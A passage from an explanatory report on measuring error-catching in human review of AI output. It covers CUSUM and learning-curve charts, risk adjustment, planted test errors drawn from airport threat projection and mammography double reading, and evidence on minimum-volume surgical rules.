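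An ordinary significance test would not solve the problem of false alarms, because its error rate holds only for a single look at the data. Someone who tests at the 5% level at ten evenly spaced points has about a 19% chance of at least one false positive. Someone who tests after every case and never stops is certain to get one eventually. The limit on a CUSUM chart already allows for checking after every case, so its designers quote a run length instead of a significance level. A total of 3 does not mean that the odds are 20 to 1 that the operator has got worse, even though e³ is about 20, because the floor at zero makes the chart pick out the worst recent run, which looks bad even when the operator has not changed.

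### Presuming that the operator is not yet competent

An ordinary CUSUM chart is based on the assumption that the operator is competent until there is evidence otherwise. This is reasonable for an experienced operator but risky for a beginner, who would count as competent on the first day. David Biau and colleagues therefore developed the learning-curve CUSUM, which starts from the assumption that the operator is not competent and signals once there is enough evidence of competence. Biau and Porcher (2010) set out the statistical theory in *A method for monitoring a process*.

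In the simplest version, the scores change sign. With the same rates of 5% and 10%, a success now adds 0.054 and a failure subtracts 0.693, and the total still can't fall below zero. If h is 2, the chart signals after 37 successes in a row, since 37 × 0.05407 is just over 2. An operator who fails on the thirty-seventh case needs about 14 more successes to pass.

An operator with a true failure rate of 5% has only a 15% chance of succeeding in all of the first 37 cases, and needs about 80 cases on average to pass. An operator who fails 10% of the time will also eventually pass through a lucky streak, after about 300 cases on average. Users of the test therefore have to limit the number of attempts or set a higher h. *Quantitative and individualized assessment of the learning curve in preoperative planning* followed two trainees learning to plan hip replacements, and chose h by simulating 10,000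 series of 120 procedures. Its error rates hold for series of that length, and a trainee who continued for longer would be more likely to pass by luck.

Biau and Porcher illustrated the test with an endoscopist learning ERCP, a procedure that examines the ducts of the liver and pancreas through a flexible tube. Over 532 procedures in eight years, the endoscopist's success rate rose from 82.0% in the first 100 to 96.1% in the last 129. The learning-curve CUSUM signalled at the 79th procedure, marking the point where performance became acceptable by the chosen standard. The endoscopist evidently kept improving long after that.

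In *HipSim*, Rölfing, Jensen and Paltved (2020) used the test to decide when 32 first-year Danish residents could move to the next level of a hip surgery simulator. They set the acceptable failure rate at 10% and simplified the scores so that a success earned one point, a failure lost seven, and a resident passed at 13 points. The residents had up to 50 attempts at each of three levels. Only 14 passed all three.

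The paper puts the chance of passing an inadequate trainee at 12% over 50 attempts, but doesn't give the failure rate it assumes for such a trainee. That rate must be well over 15%, because a trainee who fails 15% of the time has a 12% chance of succeeding in all of the first 13 attempts. Borderline trainees therefore have a higher than 12% chance of passing.

This standard is still far stricter than common practice. Rölfing and colleagues write that Scandinavian residents may often operate with little or no supervision after three to five successful supervised procedures. A trainee who fails 30% of the time has a 34% chance of succeeding in the first three. In the simulator, some residents made a critical mistake immediately after 12 successes in a row. One resident continued past the limit and took 239 attempts to finish, but later received excellent ratings for real operations.

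A hospital can monitor beginners with the learning-curve chart and switch to the ordinary chart once they qualify. Verhaeghe, El Hachem and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of operator performance during oocyte retrievals*, did this for doctors who collect eggs for fertility treatment in Angers, France. Four of the seven residents passed, after collecting eggs from 46, 53, 67 and 82 ovaries. The other three, who had absences or shorter placements, did not pass. A fixed requirement of 62 ovaries, the average among those who passed, would have held back two of the four and approved the other two too early.

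Supervisors let residents do complete procedures after a median of about 21 ovaries, and the four residents who passed on the chart did so 16 to 130 days later. The supervisors may have seen skill that the chart needed more cases to confirm, or they may have judged the residents too generously. The results can't show which, partly because residents started with the easiest patients.

Three of the five senior doctors crossed the limit of the ordinary chart at least once. Verhaeghe and colleagues describe each crossing as one suboptimal retrieval and conclude that the seniors maintained an adequate level. But a crossing reflects a run of results, not just the last one, so each was a reason to look at the preceding cases.

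Both charts are harder to explain than a moving average of the last 50 or 100 cases. *Assessing two learning curve methods for detecting when a trainee becomes proficient* (Moulis, Duflos and Debourdeau, 2024) used simulations to compare the moving average with the learning-curve CUSUM. The moving average was a reasonable choice in some settings, but it generally needed large blocks of cases to perform as well, which could keep trainees waiting longer than necessary.

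### The same failure on an easy and a hard case

The charts described so far give every failure the same score, so an operator who receives harder cases will trigger more alarms. Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000), in *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts*, solved this by basing each score on the patient's predicted risk before the operation. If p is that risk and the chart is looking for a doubling of the odds of death, the scores are

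death: W = ln[2 / (1 + p)]

survival: W = ln[1 / (1 + p)]

One study analysed 6,994 heart operations at a British centre between 1992 and 1998, and used the first two years of data to estimate how risk depended on the patient's condition.

| Patient | Predicted risk of death | Score for a death | Score for a survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 2.5% | +0.67 | −0.024 |
| High risk | about 54% | +0.26 | −0.43 |

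After a low-risk patient dies, it takes about 28 low-risk survivals to bring the total back down, but one high-risk survival more than offsets a high-risk death. If a surgeon loses one patient in ten, that result needs explaining when the patients are low-risk but is very good when they are high-risk.

The adjustment changed the conclusions about real surgeons. Only 2.5% of the trainees' patients died, compared with 6.6% overall, and an unadjusted chart signalled in early 1995 that the trainees were unusually good. An experienced surgeon's unadjusted chart signalled a problem in late 1994. Both signals disappeared after adjustment, because the trainees had been getting the easy cases and the experienced surgeon the hard ones. With h at 4.5, the adjusted chart would give a false alarm about once in 9,600 patients, or nine years at that hospital, and would detect a doubling in the odds of death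 after an average of 215 patients. A chart that added up observed minus expected deaths, with the same rate of false alarms, would take 485 patients.

Some unfairness remained because when a trainee's operation ran into serious trouble, a senior surgeon took over and the hospital counted the case as the senior's. Adjusting for the patient's condition before surgery cannot correct for that. An organisation whose junior reviewers pass difficult AI outputs to a senior colleague would have the same problem if it recorded only the person who made the final decision.

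The predicted risk also has to be hard to manipulate. Steiner and colleagues warn that surgeons who rate difficulty subjectively can, knowingly or not, inflate the expected risk until they always seem to do better than predicted. For work with AI, someone other than the operator should rate the difficulty of a case before anyone knows the outcome.

Another choice is whether to adjust the chart for the operator's experience. Doing so reversed the results for the two thyroid surgeons that Duclos and colleagues compared. The junior surgeon's chart signalled a problem after 11 operations without the adjustment, but unusually good performance after 89 operations with it. A supervisor could reasonably keep both charts.

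### Plots that look like CUSUM charts

Many surgical papers publish what they call a CUSUM without a limit, so it cannot signal anything. *Quality control of surgical and interventional procedures* (Biau, Resche-Rigon and colleagues, 2007) reviewed 31 studies and found that only 17 had used a statistical test. *An overview and critique of the use of cumulative sum methods* (Woodall, Rakovich and Steiner, 2021) examined three types of CUSUM used for learning curves. It described two as useful visual aids that are easy to over-interpret because they lack clear decision rules. It found that researchers often misread the third, which adds up the differences between each result and the average of the whole series.

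This third type usually plots operating time. The curve rises while operations take longer than the surgeon's own average and falls once they take less. Authors often present its peak as the moment when the surgeon mastered the operation.

The position of the peak depends on how many cases the researcher includes. Suppose a surgeon's operations shorten steadily from 120 minutes to 60 over 100 cases. The average is 90 minutes, which the surgeon reaches at case 50, so the curve peaks there. If the researcher had stopped after the first 50 cases, the average would have been 105 minutes and the peak would have been at case 25. Neither peak marks a change in the surgeon's rate of improvement.

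Lin, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *CUSUM learning curves*, demonstrated this with records from more than 3,000 surgeons who used surgical robots made by the researchers' employer, Intuitive Surgical. They grouped surgeons by type of operation and by how soon they had completed their first 20 cases. In all 12 groups, the peak came later when the researchers plotted the first 100 cases instead of the first 50. Among the hernia surgeons who completed their first 20 cases soonest, for example, it moved from case 14 to case 37.

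The plot also doesn't show how good the surgeon is. Rakovich, Woodall and Steiner (2022), in *Comment on the CUSUM surgical learning curve analysis in Dimitrovska et al*, point out that adding 30 minutes to every operation would leave the plot unchanged. Similarly, a reviewer whose miss rate falls from 60% to 50% would be expected to produce the same curve as one whose miss rate falls from 15% to 5% at the same pace. The lung surgery paper they criticise divided its curve into three phases of learning, although operating times had fallen in a roughly straight line.

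*Robotic‐assisted laparoscopic ureteral reimplantation using the LUAA technique* (2026) still uses such a curve to identify phases of learning, competency, proficiency and mastery. *Starting up a cementless Oxford medial unicompartmental knee arthroplasty practice* (2026) finds turning points at cases 55 and 130 of 200 knee replacements, and calls the last phase mastery even though operating time increased slightly in that phase.

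For most questions about learning, Woodall and colleagues recommend fitting a curve to the results. This suits a researcher who wants to know how quickly people improve, but a supervisor who has to decide today whether to step in still needs a chart with a limit.

### Separate charts for the AI and the operator

A signal from a CUSUM chart of the team failure rate does not show whether the AI or the operator has changed. Steiner and colleagues raised the same difficulty in surgery, where the fault may lie with another member of the surgical team or with care before or after the operation. The formula for a human-AI team's failure rate shows how different causes can have the same effect, most simply when the operator never makes a correct output wrong.

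| Situation | AI error rate | Operator's miss rate | Team failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| AI gets worse | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Operator stops catching errors | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| AI improves and operator stops catching errors | 5% | 100% | 5% |

The chart records failures at the same rate in the second and third situations, so it will signal equally soon in both, but one requires a software repair and the other a conversation with the operator. The fourth situation is more dangerous because the operator has become useless as a safeguard and the chart has nothing to detect.

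A learning-curve chart of team results could be just as misleading. If the AI is wrong in only 2% of cases, an operator who approves everything without looking has a 47% chance of getting 37 successes in a row, and so qualifying because of the AI's accuracy alone.

The organisation therefore needs one chart for the AI's errors and another for the operator's misses. It updates the AI's chart after every case, based on whether the output was right before anyone edited it. With an acceptable error rate of 10% and an unacceptable one of 20%, an error adds 0.693 to the chart's score and a correct output subtracts 0.118. Everyone who uses the same version of the AI can contribute cases to this chart, so a fault may show up within days.

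The operator's chart is updated only when the AI has made an error. If the acceptable miss rate is 50% and the unacceptable one is 75%, a miss adds 0.405 and a catch subtracts 0.693. With h at 3, a chart that starts at zero needs at least eight misses to signal, even if the operator catches nothing. That takes about 80 cases if the AI is wrong 10% of the time and about 800 if it is wrong 1% of the time, so a failing operator takes longer to detect when the AI is better. Where operators often spoil correct outputs, a third chart can track those mistakes, and it will move much faster because most outputs are correct.

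Even separate charts for the AI and the operator don't fully isolate the causes, because the operator's miss rate also depends on which errors the AI makes. In the earlier example of two software updates, Update B lowered the AI's error rate but moved its errors to places where the operator had learned not to look. The catch rate fell from 80% to 22%, although the operator was working as before. The operator's chart would have signalled, and the AI's would not have. If many operators' charts rise together soon after an update, the update is a more likely cause than many operators becoming careless at once. It would make sense to restart every operator's chart with each new version, and to use the learning-curve chart until operators have shown that they can catch the new version's errors.

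Hospitals have begun to chart the AI's performance. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (2022) recommends monitoring medical algorithms with control charts and having the developer, clinicians, IT staff and statisticians look for the cause of each alarm. But *State of the AI* (2026), by Cook, Klug and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic, found few published reports of practical experience with monitoring. The clinic, a large American hospital group, has put 17 of its own radiology algorithms into use.

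*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (2026) describes risk-adjusted CUSUM charts for commercial software that reads chest X-rays. The charts track how often each product reports a finding, adjusted for the patient's age and sex, and signal if it starts to report too many or too few. This is easy to automate because nobody has to check whether the software was right, but it measures accuracy only indirectly. A winter outbreak of pneumonia could set off an alarm even if the software worked perfectly, and the chart would not signal if the software began to miss some cases and falsely report an equal number.

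An operator's chart can count a missed AI error only if somebody knows that the AI was wrong. Ordinary records contain mainly the errors that someone noticed, and the operator's own catches are the easiest of these to count. Suppose an operator catches 25 of every 100 AI errors and misses 75, but only a third of the misses ever come to light. The chart then records 25 catches and 25 misses, so the miss rate appears to be 50%, the rate the supervisor had decided to accept, when it is really 75%. Planting cases with known AI errors is one way to measure the misses that ordinary records leave out.

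## Measuring how often overseers catch errors when errors are rare

The fewer errors an AI makes, the less its overseer's ordinary work reveals about how often the overseer catches them. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output, cites a finding that 1.47% of AI-written clinical summaries contained invented statements. A clinician who reviews 30 summaries a day would encounter one about every two days and would need about 11 months of work to encounter 100. Even then, nobody would know how many the clinician had missed.

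An organisation can get better data by planting errors in ordinary work, by having a second person review a random sample without seeing the first person's decisions, or by giving all operators the same set of test cases with known answers. Airport security relies on planted cases, and British breast screening uses both second readers and test sets.

### How many known errors an estimate needs

If an operator catches a share c of N known errors, the 95% interval for the true catch rate is approximately

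c ± 1.96 · √(c(1 − c)/N)

If an operator catches 80 of 100 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 80%, with a standard error of 4 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval of about 72% to 88%. At four planted errors a day, collecting these data takes 25 working days per operator.

| Planted errors | 95% interval around an 80% catch rate | Working days at four a day |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | ± 16 points | 6 |
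| 100 | ± 8 points | 25 |
| 400 | ± 4 points | 100 |
| 1,600 | ± 2 points | 400 |

Detecting a change in the catch rate takes longer than estimating the rate once. By the sample-size formula for comparing two rates, confirming a fall from 80% to 70% requires about 290 planted errors before the change and 290 after it, which takes 73 working days for each set. Planted errors can therefore reveal a sharp drop in the catch rate within weeks, but a slow decline could continue for months before it could be confirmed.

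An operator who rejected every output would catch every planted error, so the organisation also needs to know how often the operator rejects correct outputs.

### Threat images in real bags

The idea of planting targets is older than airport screening. According to Schwaninger and Wales, the psychologist Donald Broadbent discussed it in 1964 for people who watched radar screens or inspected factory goods. The airport version, threat image projection, adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the threat was a projected one. If it was, the screener examines the bag's image again without it; otherwise, staff search the bag. The system records whether the screener caught or missed each projected threat.

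Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million projections shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They measured the reliability of the screeners' scores, which is the share of the variation that comes from real differences between people rather than chance. In the first half-year, 93 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, enough for a rough grouping. It took 159 images to reach 0.8, the minimum the researchers recommend if a low score has consequences such as compulsory retraining.

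By the last half-year those numbers had doubled, to 189 and 324, and 82% of screeners had not seen enough images for a reliability of 0.8. Average scores had risen to around 90%, so screeners' scores differed less. Buser and colleagues suggest replacing the easiest images when this happens.

Some of the rise in scores may come from skill the screeners gained, but the data can't separate this from familiarity with the images or changes in who the airport employed. The screeners had been seeing images from the same libraries for years, and the airport replaced as little as 10% of the images annually.

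To find out whether projection scores reflect real performance, Buser and colleagues compared them with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which auditors tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found the item in 79% of these tests. A screener whose projection score was one standard deviation higher had about 46% higher odds of finding it, roughly the difference between 79% and 85%. Screeners caught projected threats more often than they caught the items in covert tests, so projection scores are better for comparing screeners than for estimating what share of real threats they would catch.

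### A second reader who finds what the first one missed

In English breast screening, two people normally read each mammogram. If the second reader finds a cancer that the first passed as normal, the programme has a record of a real miss without planting test cases. An audit template from the Royal College of Radiologists gives about 10% as the expected share of cancers that only one reader finds, and lists a share below 5% or above 15% as a possible sign of a problem.

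The same method works for AI output, but it requires reviewing many cases. If the AI is wrong in 2% of cases and the second reviewer detects 80% of its errors, the second reviewer must review 6,250 cases to find 100 errors.

Using a second reviewer to estimate the operator's catch rate tends to overestimate it. The natural estimate is the share of the errors found by the second reviewer that the operator also caught. Suppose that half of an AI's errors are easy and half are hard, and that the operator and the second reviewer each catch 95% of the easy ones and 25% of the hard ones. The operator's true catch rate is 60%, but the estimate is about 80%, because the second reviewer finds mostly easy errors, which the operator usually caught too, and errors that both people miss are not counted.

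A second reviewer who knows the first decision may simply agree with it, which makes this problem worse. Among 88 breast screening readers in a six-country survey (Michalopoulou, Darker and colleagues, 2025, *Breast imaging readers' performance in the PERFORMS test-set based assessment scheme*), 69% worked in pairs that read independently, and 17% worked in pairs where the second reader was told the first reader's opinion.

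AI systems could help the second reviewer find more errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review the papers. The best system caught 71 errors, and together they caught 93. In all seven that they missed, Litvak had deleted information from a paper. A human reviewer who relied on these systems might overlook the same gaps.

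### Test sets for mammogram readers

Every breast screening reader in the UK must take part in PERFORMS, a scheme that issues sets of 60 difficult mammograms twice a year. Biopsies have confirmed the cancers, and the normal cases have stayed normal for three years. The scheme records how many cancers each reader finds and how many normal cases the reader correctly identifies as normal. Its organisers contact readers with unusually low scores and offer them training.

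*The relationship between missed breast cancers on mammography* (Chen, James and colleagues, 2021) compared 536 readers' misses on the test with their misses in real screening, which were cancers they missed as first reader but a second reader caught. The correlation was 0.228, so test results accounted for only about 5% of the variation in real misses.

The test may be better than the correlation suggests, because the real figures are based on so few cases. A reader who does the required 1,500 first readings a year will find about 35 cancers in three years. If second readers find another 5% to 10%, that reader has two to four recorded misses, and chance could easily double or halve the number. Such small numbers would weaken the correlation even if the test were excellent. *Look how far we have come*, a paper on training screen readers, notes that clinical audits can take several years to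 collect enough data to judge a reader.

Test sets also contain few cancers. The six-country study used a shorter set in which 18 breasts contained cancer, and the 110 readers' detection rates ranged from 0% to 100%. A reader who found 14 of the 18 scored 78%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 55% to 91%. One sitting is enough to identify a reader who misses nearly every cancer, but not to rank the readers in the middle.

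The test results and the real records show different effects of experience. Scott and Gale's *How much is enough?* (2007) covered 451 readers. Those with more than ten years' experience found more of the cancers in a PERFORMS test set than newer readers did, and those with 11 to 15 years also recalled more of the healthy women. Once the analysis included years of experience, the number of films read each week made no significant difference.

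Real screening showed nearly the opposite. Chen, James and colleagues (2023), in *Performance of radiologists and radiographers in double reading mammograms*, examined a year of English screening, with 1.4 million mammograms and 401 readers. The more experienced readers raised fewer false alarms but found about as many cancers. Readers with more than ten years' experience recalled 4.8% of women and found 7.75 cancers per 1,000 women, while those with five years or fewer recalled 5.8% and found 7.71.

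The studies are more than eight years apart, and digital images have replaced film since the first. Readers may also behave differently in a test, where they know that cancers are common and that a false alarm won't lead to a needless biopsy. Either way, a test set alone would have been misleading about what experienced readers do better.

PERFORMS measures how well people read mammograms on their own. To measure oversight, a test set would have to show the AI's output next to each case, including wrong outputs. This is feasible because an AI has already read the same 600 PERFORMS cases as human readers, as *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* (2025) describes. The cases the AI got wrong could be used to test people who work with it.

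### Rare errors are easier to miss

Planting errors makes errors more common, which changes how well people detect them. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) recounts the experiment that drew wide attention to this problem, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. When the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets that people missed rose from 7% to 30%.

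*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets are rare, people demand more evidence before they report one, but their ability to tell targets from other things does not reliably change. They therefore miss more targets and raise fewer false alarms. The effect did not differ significantly between novices and professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners, so experience seems to offer little protection. Effects were larger in small studies than in big ones, which suggests the published average is somewhat too high.

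For someone who reviews AI output, planted errors distort the error rate more when the workload is small. If an AI is wrong in 2% of cases and an organisation plants four errors a day, about 3% of outputs will be wrong for an operator who reviews 400 a day, and about 15% for one who reviews 31. The second operator's catch rate is therefore measured while errors are about seven times as common as they would be with the AI alone.

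Planting errors may also change how much an operator chooses to check. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gave an AI reviewer drafts in which a full check took 27 minutes and a missed error meant losing ten hours. Checking everything was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of the drafts contained an error, and the reviewer checked more as the stated error rate rose. The experiment involved no people, but a person who weighed the time the same way would also check more thoroughly once planting had pushed the error rate past the threshold.

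One remedy is to plant errors permanently and at a steady rate, so that operators are measured under the same conditions they work in. This might also help them catch more errors. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students look for a letter T among L shapes, with a T in 10% of the displays. When they mixed in 50 extra displays that contained a T, and pointed it out after each answer, the students found more of the Ts in the regular displays without raising more false alarms.

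In a second experiment, the students looked for either a T or an O. Planting targets of only one letter improved detection of that letter but not the other. Eye tracking in a third experiment showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the letter planted more often, but did not inspect more shapes overall. Permanent planting could therefore raise an operator's detection rate for familiar errors without lowering the miss rate for unfamiliar ones.

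The alternative is to plant errors so rarely that the overall error rate hardly changes, but at one planted error every two working days, collecting 100 takes 200 working days. An organisation could get an answer sooner by pooling results from many operators, though this would give the catch rate of the group rather than of any one person.

### Planted errors that look like real ones

Screeners sometimes recognise a projected threat because it looks artificial. Buser and colleagues cite a study in which screeners judged about a third of the images at one airport unrealistic. An operator who can spot planted cases will score well even without checking anything else carefully. The best source of realistic cases is a log of the AI's real errors, and an organisation can test the planted cases by asking experienced colleagues to pick them out. If the colleagues do better than chance, the operators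 might too. But a reliable AI makes few new errors to add to the log, and operators who discuss their work will soon recognise the old ones.

A log also contains only errors that somebody noticed. The clinical summaries cited in *Flow-by-Flow* left something out in 3.45% of cases, more than twice as often as they invented something. Suppose that an operator catches 90% of inventions but only 30% of omissions. If 90 of 100 planted errors are inventions because those are easier to notice and collect, the operator catches 84% of the errors. If the planted errors had the same mix as the clinical summaries, the operator would catch about 48%.

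The organisation can avoid this by reporting a separate catch rate for each kind of error. It can then weight the rates by how often each kind occurs, which it has to estimate from blind second review. It has to repeat that estimate when the developer releases a new version, because the new version may make different errors. Until second reviewers have found some of these, the planted cases only measure how well operators catch the previous version's errors.

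### Keeping planted errors out of real use

Unlike a projected bomb, which exists only on the screen, a planted error in a draft prescription or a message to a patient could hurt someone if the operator approved it. The software therefore has to keep the original output, block the altered one whatever the operator decides, and return the original for ordinary review. A fault in the blocking software could still release the error. Using closed cases is safer, though operators may recognize them by an old date or a familiar name. Neither method suits urgent work, where even a short interruption could do harm.

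Feedback can also lead overseers to dismiss real errors. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see threats only as projected images may assume a bag is safe when the system tells them no image was projected, and so dismiss a real threat they had noticed. An operator who flags an AI's output and learns that it was not a planted case could make the same mistake. To counter this, the airport also runs covert tests with real objects, but these are costly, and the 474 screeners in the study took an average of only two or three each over four years.

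### Tests of people who review AI output

Some recent experiments on AI assistance have used planted errors, but mostly to measure how often groups catch them. The simulation with 20 primary care physicians included only four faulty replies, too few to assess any one physician. A physician who caught two of the four could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 15% to 85%.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates AI checks on payments in the main American food assistance programme, assuming that human reviewers correct 80% of the real errors the AI flags. If reviewers checked only what the AI flagged, 17 jurisdictions would meet the target for payment errors at a 60% correction rate, and 21 would at 100%. Planting a few hundred errors would show which of these correction rates is closer to the truth.

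## What minimum-volume and licensing rules have achieved

Estimating one person's catch rate can take hundreds of known errors, so most authorities that license skilled work instead require a minimum number of cases or hours. Governments have introduced, raised, suspended and restored such minimums, which lets researchers compare results before and after each change. Strictly enforced rules change where patients have surgery and who gets hired, but there is much less evidence on whether they save lives.

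### Minimum volumes in German hospitals

In 2004 Germany's Federal Joint Committee (G-BA), which represents doctors, hospitals and health insurers, set yearly minimums for several procedures. A hospital had to perform at least five complex operations on the oesophagus a year to keep offering them, and the same minimum applied to complex operations on the pancreas. Both minimums rose to ten in 2006.

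Many German hospitals kept operating despite falling below the minimum volume. *Minimum volume standards in German hospitals* (De Cruppé, Malik and Geraedts, 2015) compared hospitals' own reports for 2006, 2008 and 2010 and found no shift of patients towards busier hospitals for any of six procedures. In 2010, 43.5% of the hospitals that operated on the oesophagus and 28.9% of those that operated on the pancreas did fewer than ten such operations. These hospitals treated about 14% of oesophageal patients and 7% of pancreatic patients (the paper's summary swaps these two figures).

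Later increases in the minimum volumes had more effect. The table's figures on the oesophagus come from WIdO, the research institute of the AOK health insurers. Its figures on the pancreas come from AOK (2025), and those on lung cancer come from *Effects of First Time Minimum Volume Regulation on the Surgical Treatment* (Riedel, Ried and colleagues, 2026).

| Operation | Yearly minimum per hospital site | Change |
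|---|---|---|
| Oesophagus | From 10 to 26 in 2023 | Share of operations at hospitals doing fewer than 26 fell from 42% to 23% in one year |
| Pancreas | From 10 to 20 by 2025 | 286 sites have permission for 2026, almost a third fewer than in 2023 |
| Lung cancer | None before 2024, then 40, then 75 | Share of operations at sites doing 75 or more rose from 66% to 90% in two years |

The pancreas figures are evidence of compliance, which is a necessary first step, but they include no patient outcomes. AOK's chair nevertheless took them as evidence that minimums work. The lung cancer data have the same limit, as Riedel and colleagues acknowledge. Exemptions also let 24 of the remaining 135 lung surgery sites operate below the minimum.

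Riedel and colleagues cite 2024 death rates for lung operations of 2.4% across all German hospitals and 2.1% at those doing 75 or more. Since the larger hospitals treated most of the patients, the rate at the others must have been roughly 4% to 5%. If volume caused that gap, it is large enough to make moving patients to larger hospitals worthwhile, but the figures are not adjusted for how ill the patients were. For pancreatic surgery, the official evaluation needs patient data from 2018 to 2026 (G-BA, 2026), so its results cannot arrive before 2027.

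### A minimum that Germany switched off and on

The minimum for knee replacements, 50 a year from 2006, led to a lawsuit over whether the evidence supported that number. The committee suspended the rule from 2011 to 2014 and restored it in 2015, after the Federal Social Court upheld it. In *Impact of suspending minimum volume requirements for knee arthroplasty on hospitals*, De Cruppé, Ortwein and colleagues (2020) used the suspension as a natural experiment. Among 1,055 hospitals, the share doing 1 to 49 knee replacements a year rose from 10% to 25%. Hospitals in this group treated 2,837 patients in 2010 and 7,095 in 2014.

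The total number of knee replacements in Germany also changed with the rule, falling from about 147,000 in 2010 to 127,000 in 2013, then rising to 148,000 by 2017. De Cruppé and colleagues conclude that hospitals mainly adjusted their own caseloads instead of sending patients elsewhere. If so, the minimum may have encouraged some hospitals to operate on people who could have waited or managed without surgery.

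However, hospitals near the threshold can explain only part of the fall. The number of hospitals doing at least 50 operations dropped by 98. Even if each of those 98 had cut 40 operations a year, that would explain about a quarter of the decline in the study's hospitals. A change in how hospitals documented cases accounts for half of the national drop in 2012. Still, any quota gives people slightly short of it a reason to find more cases, and an employee who needs a certain number of AI reviews to stay qualified could easily click through some simple ones.

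The effect on patients is unclear. Hospitals below the minimum did slightly better on three measures of good practice, such as giving antibiotics before surgery, but the differences were small and not adjusted for case mix. Privacy rules hid most of the figures on deaths, infections and repeat operations at small hospitals. In other German data cited in the paper, the in-hospital death rate was 0.18% at hospitals below the minimum and 0.13% at those above it. If that difference were entirely due to volume, moving all 7,095 patients to larger hospitals would have prevented three or four deaths a year.

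### France, England and Ontario

Levaillant and colleagues report that French health authorities considered thresholds for cancer surgery in 2007. The resulting rule required a hospital to perform 30 digestive cancer operations a year, on any digestive organ, according to the survey *Western European Variation in the Organization of Esophageal Cancer Surgical Care*. A hospital could qualify with 29 bowel operations and one on the oesophagus. The breadth of the rule may be one reason why the French hospitals that Payet and colleagues studied averaged so few pancreatic operations, although their study did not test the thresholds.

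France has since begun to introduce a separate minimum of five oesophageal operations. Germany's is 26, and British centres serve areas large enough to provide about 50 operations on the oesophagus and stomach combined. This range suggests that the evidence doesn't support a single number, and that each country has balanced safety and access in its own way. None of the countries in the survey reported a minimum for individual surgeons, although the evidence that practice helps is stronger for surgeons than for hospitals.

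Some programmes have coincided with large falls in deaths. *Effects of new minimum volume standards in visceral surgery on healthcare*, a German study of the views of care providers in Brandenburg, recounts that England concentrated surgery for oesophageal and stomach cancer from 113 centres into 34. The median number of patients per centre rose from 21 to 55 a year, and deaths within 30 days fell from 7.4% to 2.5%. Part of the fall in deaths would probably have happened anyway. Among American Medicare patients, deaths after oesophageal cancer surgery fell from 6.7% in 2005 to 5.0% in 2016, and results improved both at hospitals that met a recommended minimum volume and at those that did not.

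A comparison of two Canadian provinces deals better with this problem. Ontario had a strategy for concentrating pancreatic surgery and Quebec did not. The share of patients operated on in specialised centres rose in both provinces, but the death rate fell only in Ontario. This is evidence for Ontario's strategy, but not necessarily for higher volume, because volume also rose in Quebec's centres. Other changes under Ontario's strategy may have mattered more.

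Few studies have evaluated the effects of minimum-volume rules. According to *Development of a core outcome set for studies on centralization*, a systematic review found nine eligible studies among more than 13,000 records. *MIVOS project on minimum frequency of hospital interventions*, an account by the Brandenburg medical school (MHB), which conducted a review of these rules, concludes that they may improve treatment but that conclusive evidence is lacking.

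### The Volume Pledge

The best-known minimum-volume rule in the United States is voluntary. The Armstrong Institute's *Weighing the Need for Surgical Volume Thresholds* (2015) reports that in May 2015 Dartmouth-Hitchcock, the University of Michigan and Johns Hopkins promised that their hospitals and surgeons would stop doing any of ten risky procedures unless they met a yearly minimum. For lung cancer surgery, the minimum was 40 operations for a hospital and 20 for a surgeon.

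Farjah, Grau-Sepulveda and colleagues (2020), in *Volume Pledge is Not Associated with Better Short-Term Outcomes After Lung Cancer*, applied those two numbers to 32,183 patients from 2015 to 2017. In 52% of cases, both the hospital and the surgeon met the minimum. After adjustment, these patients were no less likely than the others to die or have complications, though they went home half a day sooner. If about 2% of patients died, groups this large would usually reveal a difference of half a percentage point, so a large benefit is unlikely.

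Few hospitals would meet the thresholds for rarer operations. *Potential Impact of "Take the Volume Pledge" on Access and Outcomes* (2019) used American cancer records from 2006 to 2012. Of the hospitals that operated on the oesophagus, 1.6% met the pledge's minimum, and 78% of patients went to hospitals that did not. Hospitals that sometimes reached the threshold did about as well as those that always reached it, while those that never reached it generally did worst.

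That pattern favours a low minimum, which would stop hospitals that rarely do an operation from offering it, without affecting those with moderate volumes. Peter Pronovost, a patient safety researcher at Johns Hopkins who backed the pledge, makes a similar point in the Armstrong Institute's *Why Surgical Volumes Should Be Public*. He writes that patients gain little by choosing a hospital with 20 cases over one with 19, but benefit from avoiding hospitals that rarely do the operation.

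These studies tested the pledge's numbers on hospitals in general, most of which had never signed it, so they don't show what happened at the three systems that did. The numbers may also suit some operations better than others. The Leapfrog Group, an American organisation that represents employers who buy health care, recommends its own minimums. In Medicare records for 2016, 3.8% of pancreatic cancer patients died at hospitals that met Leapfrog's minimum and 5.7% at hospitals that did not. Death rates for cancers of the oesophagus, lung and rectum did not differ significantly.

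The burden of travel depends on where patients live. In Medicare records from 2016 to 2018, for 80% of the operations at network hospitals that fell short of Leapfrog's minimums, the same network had a hospital in the same region that met the minimum, at a median distance of 29 miles from the patient's home. Pronovost acknowledges that some rural patients live hundreds of miles from a busy hospital. The providers in Brandenburg worried that local hospitals that stop doing these operations may also become worse at diagnosing these diseases and treating late complications, and may find it harder to train doctors.

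### Good surgeons below the threshold

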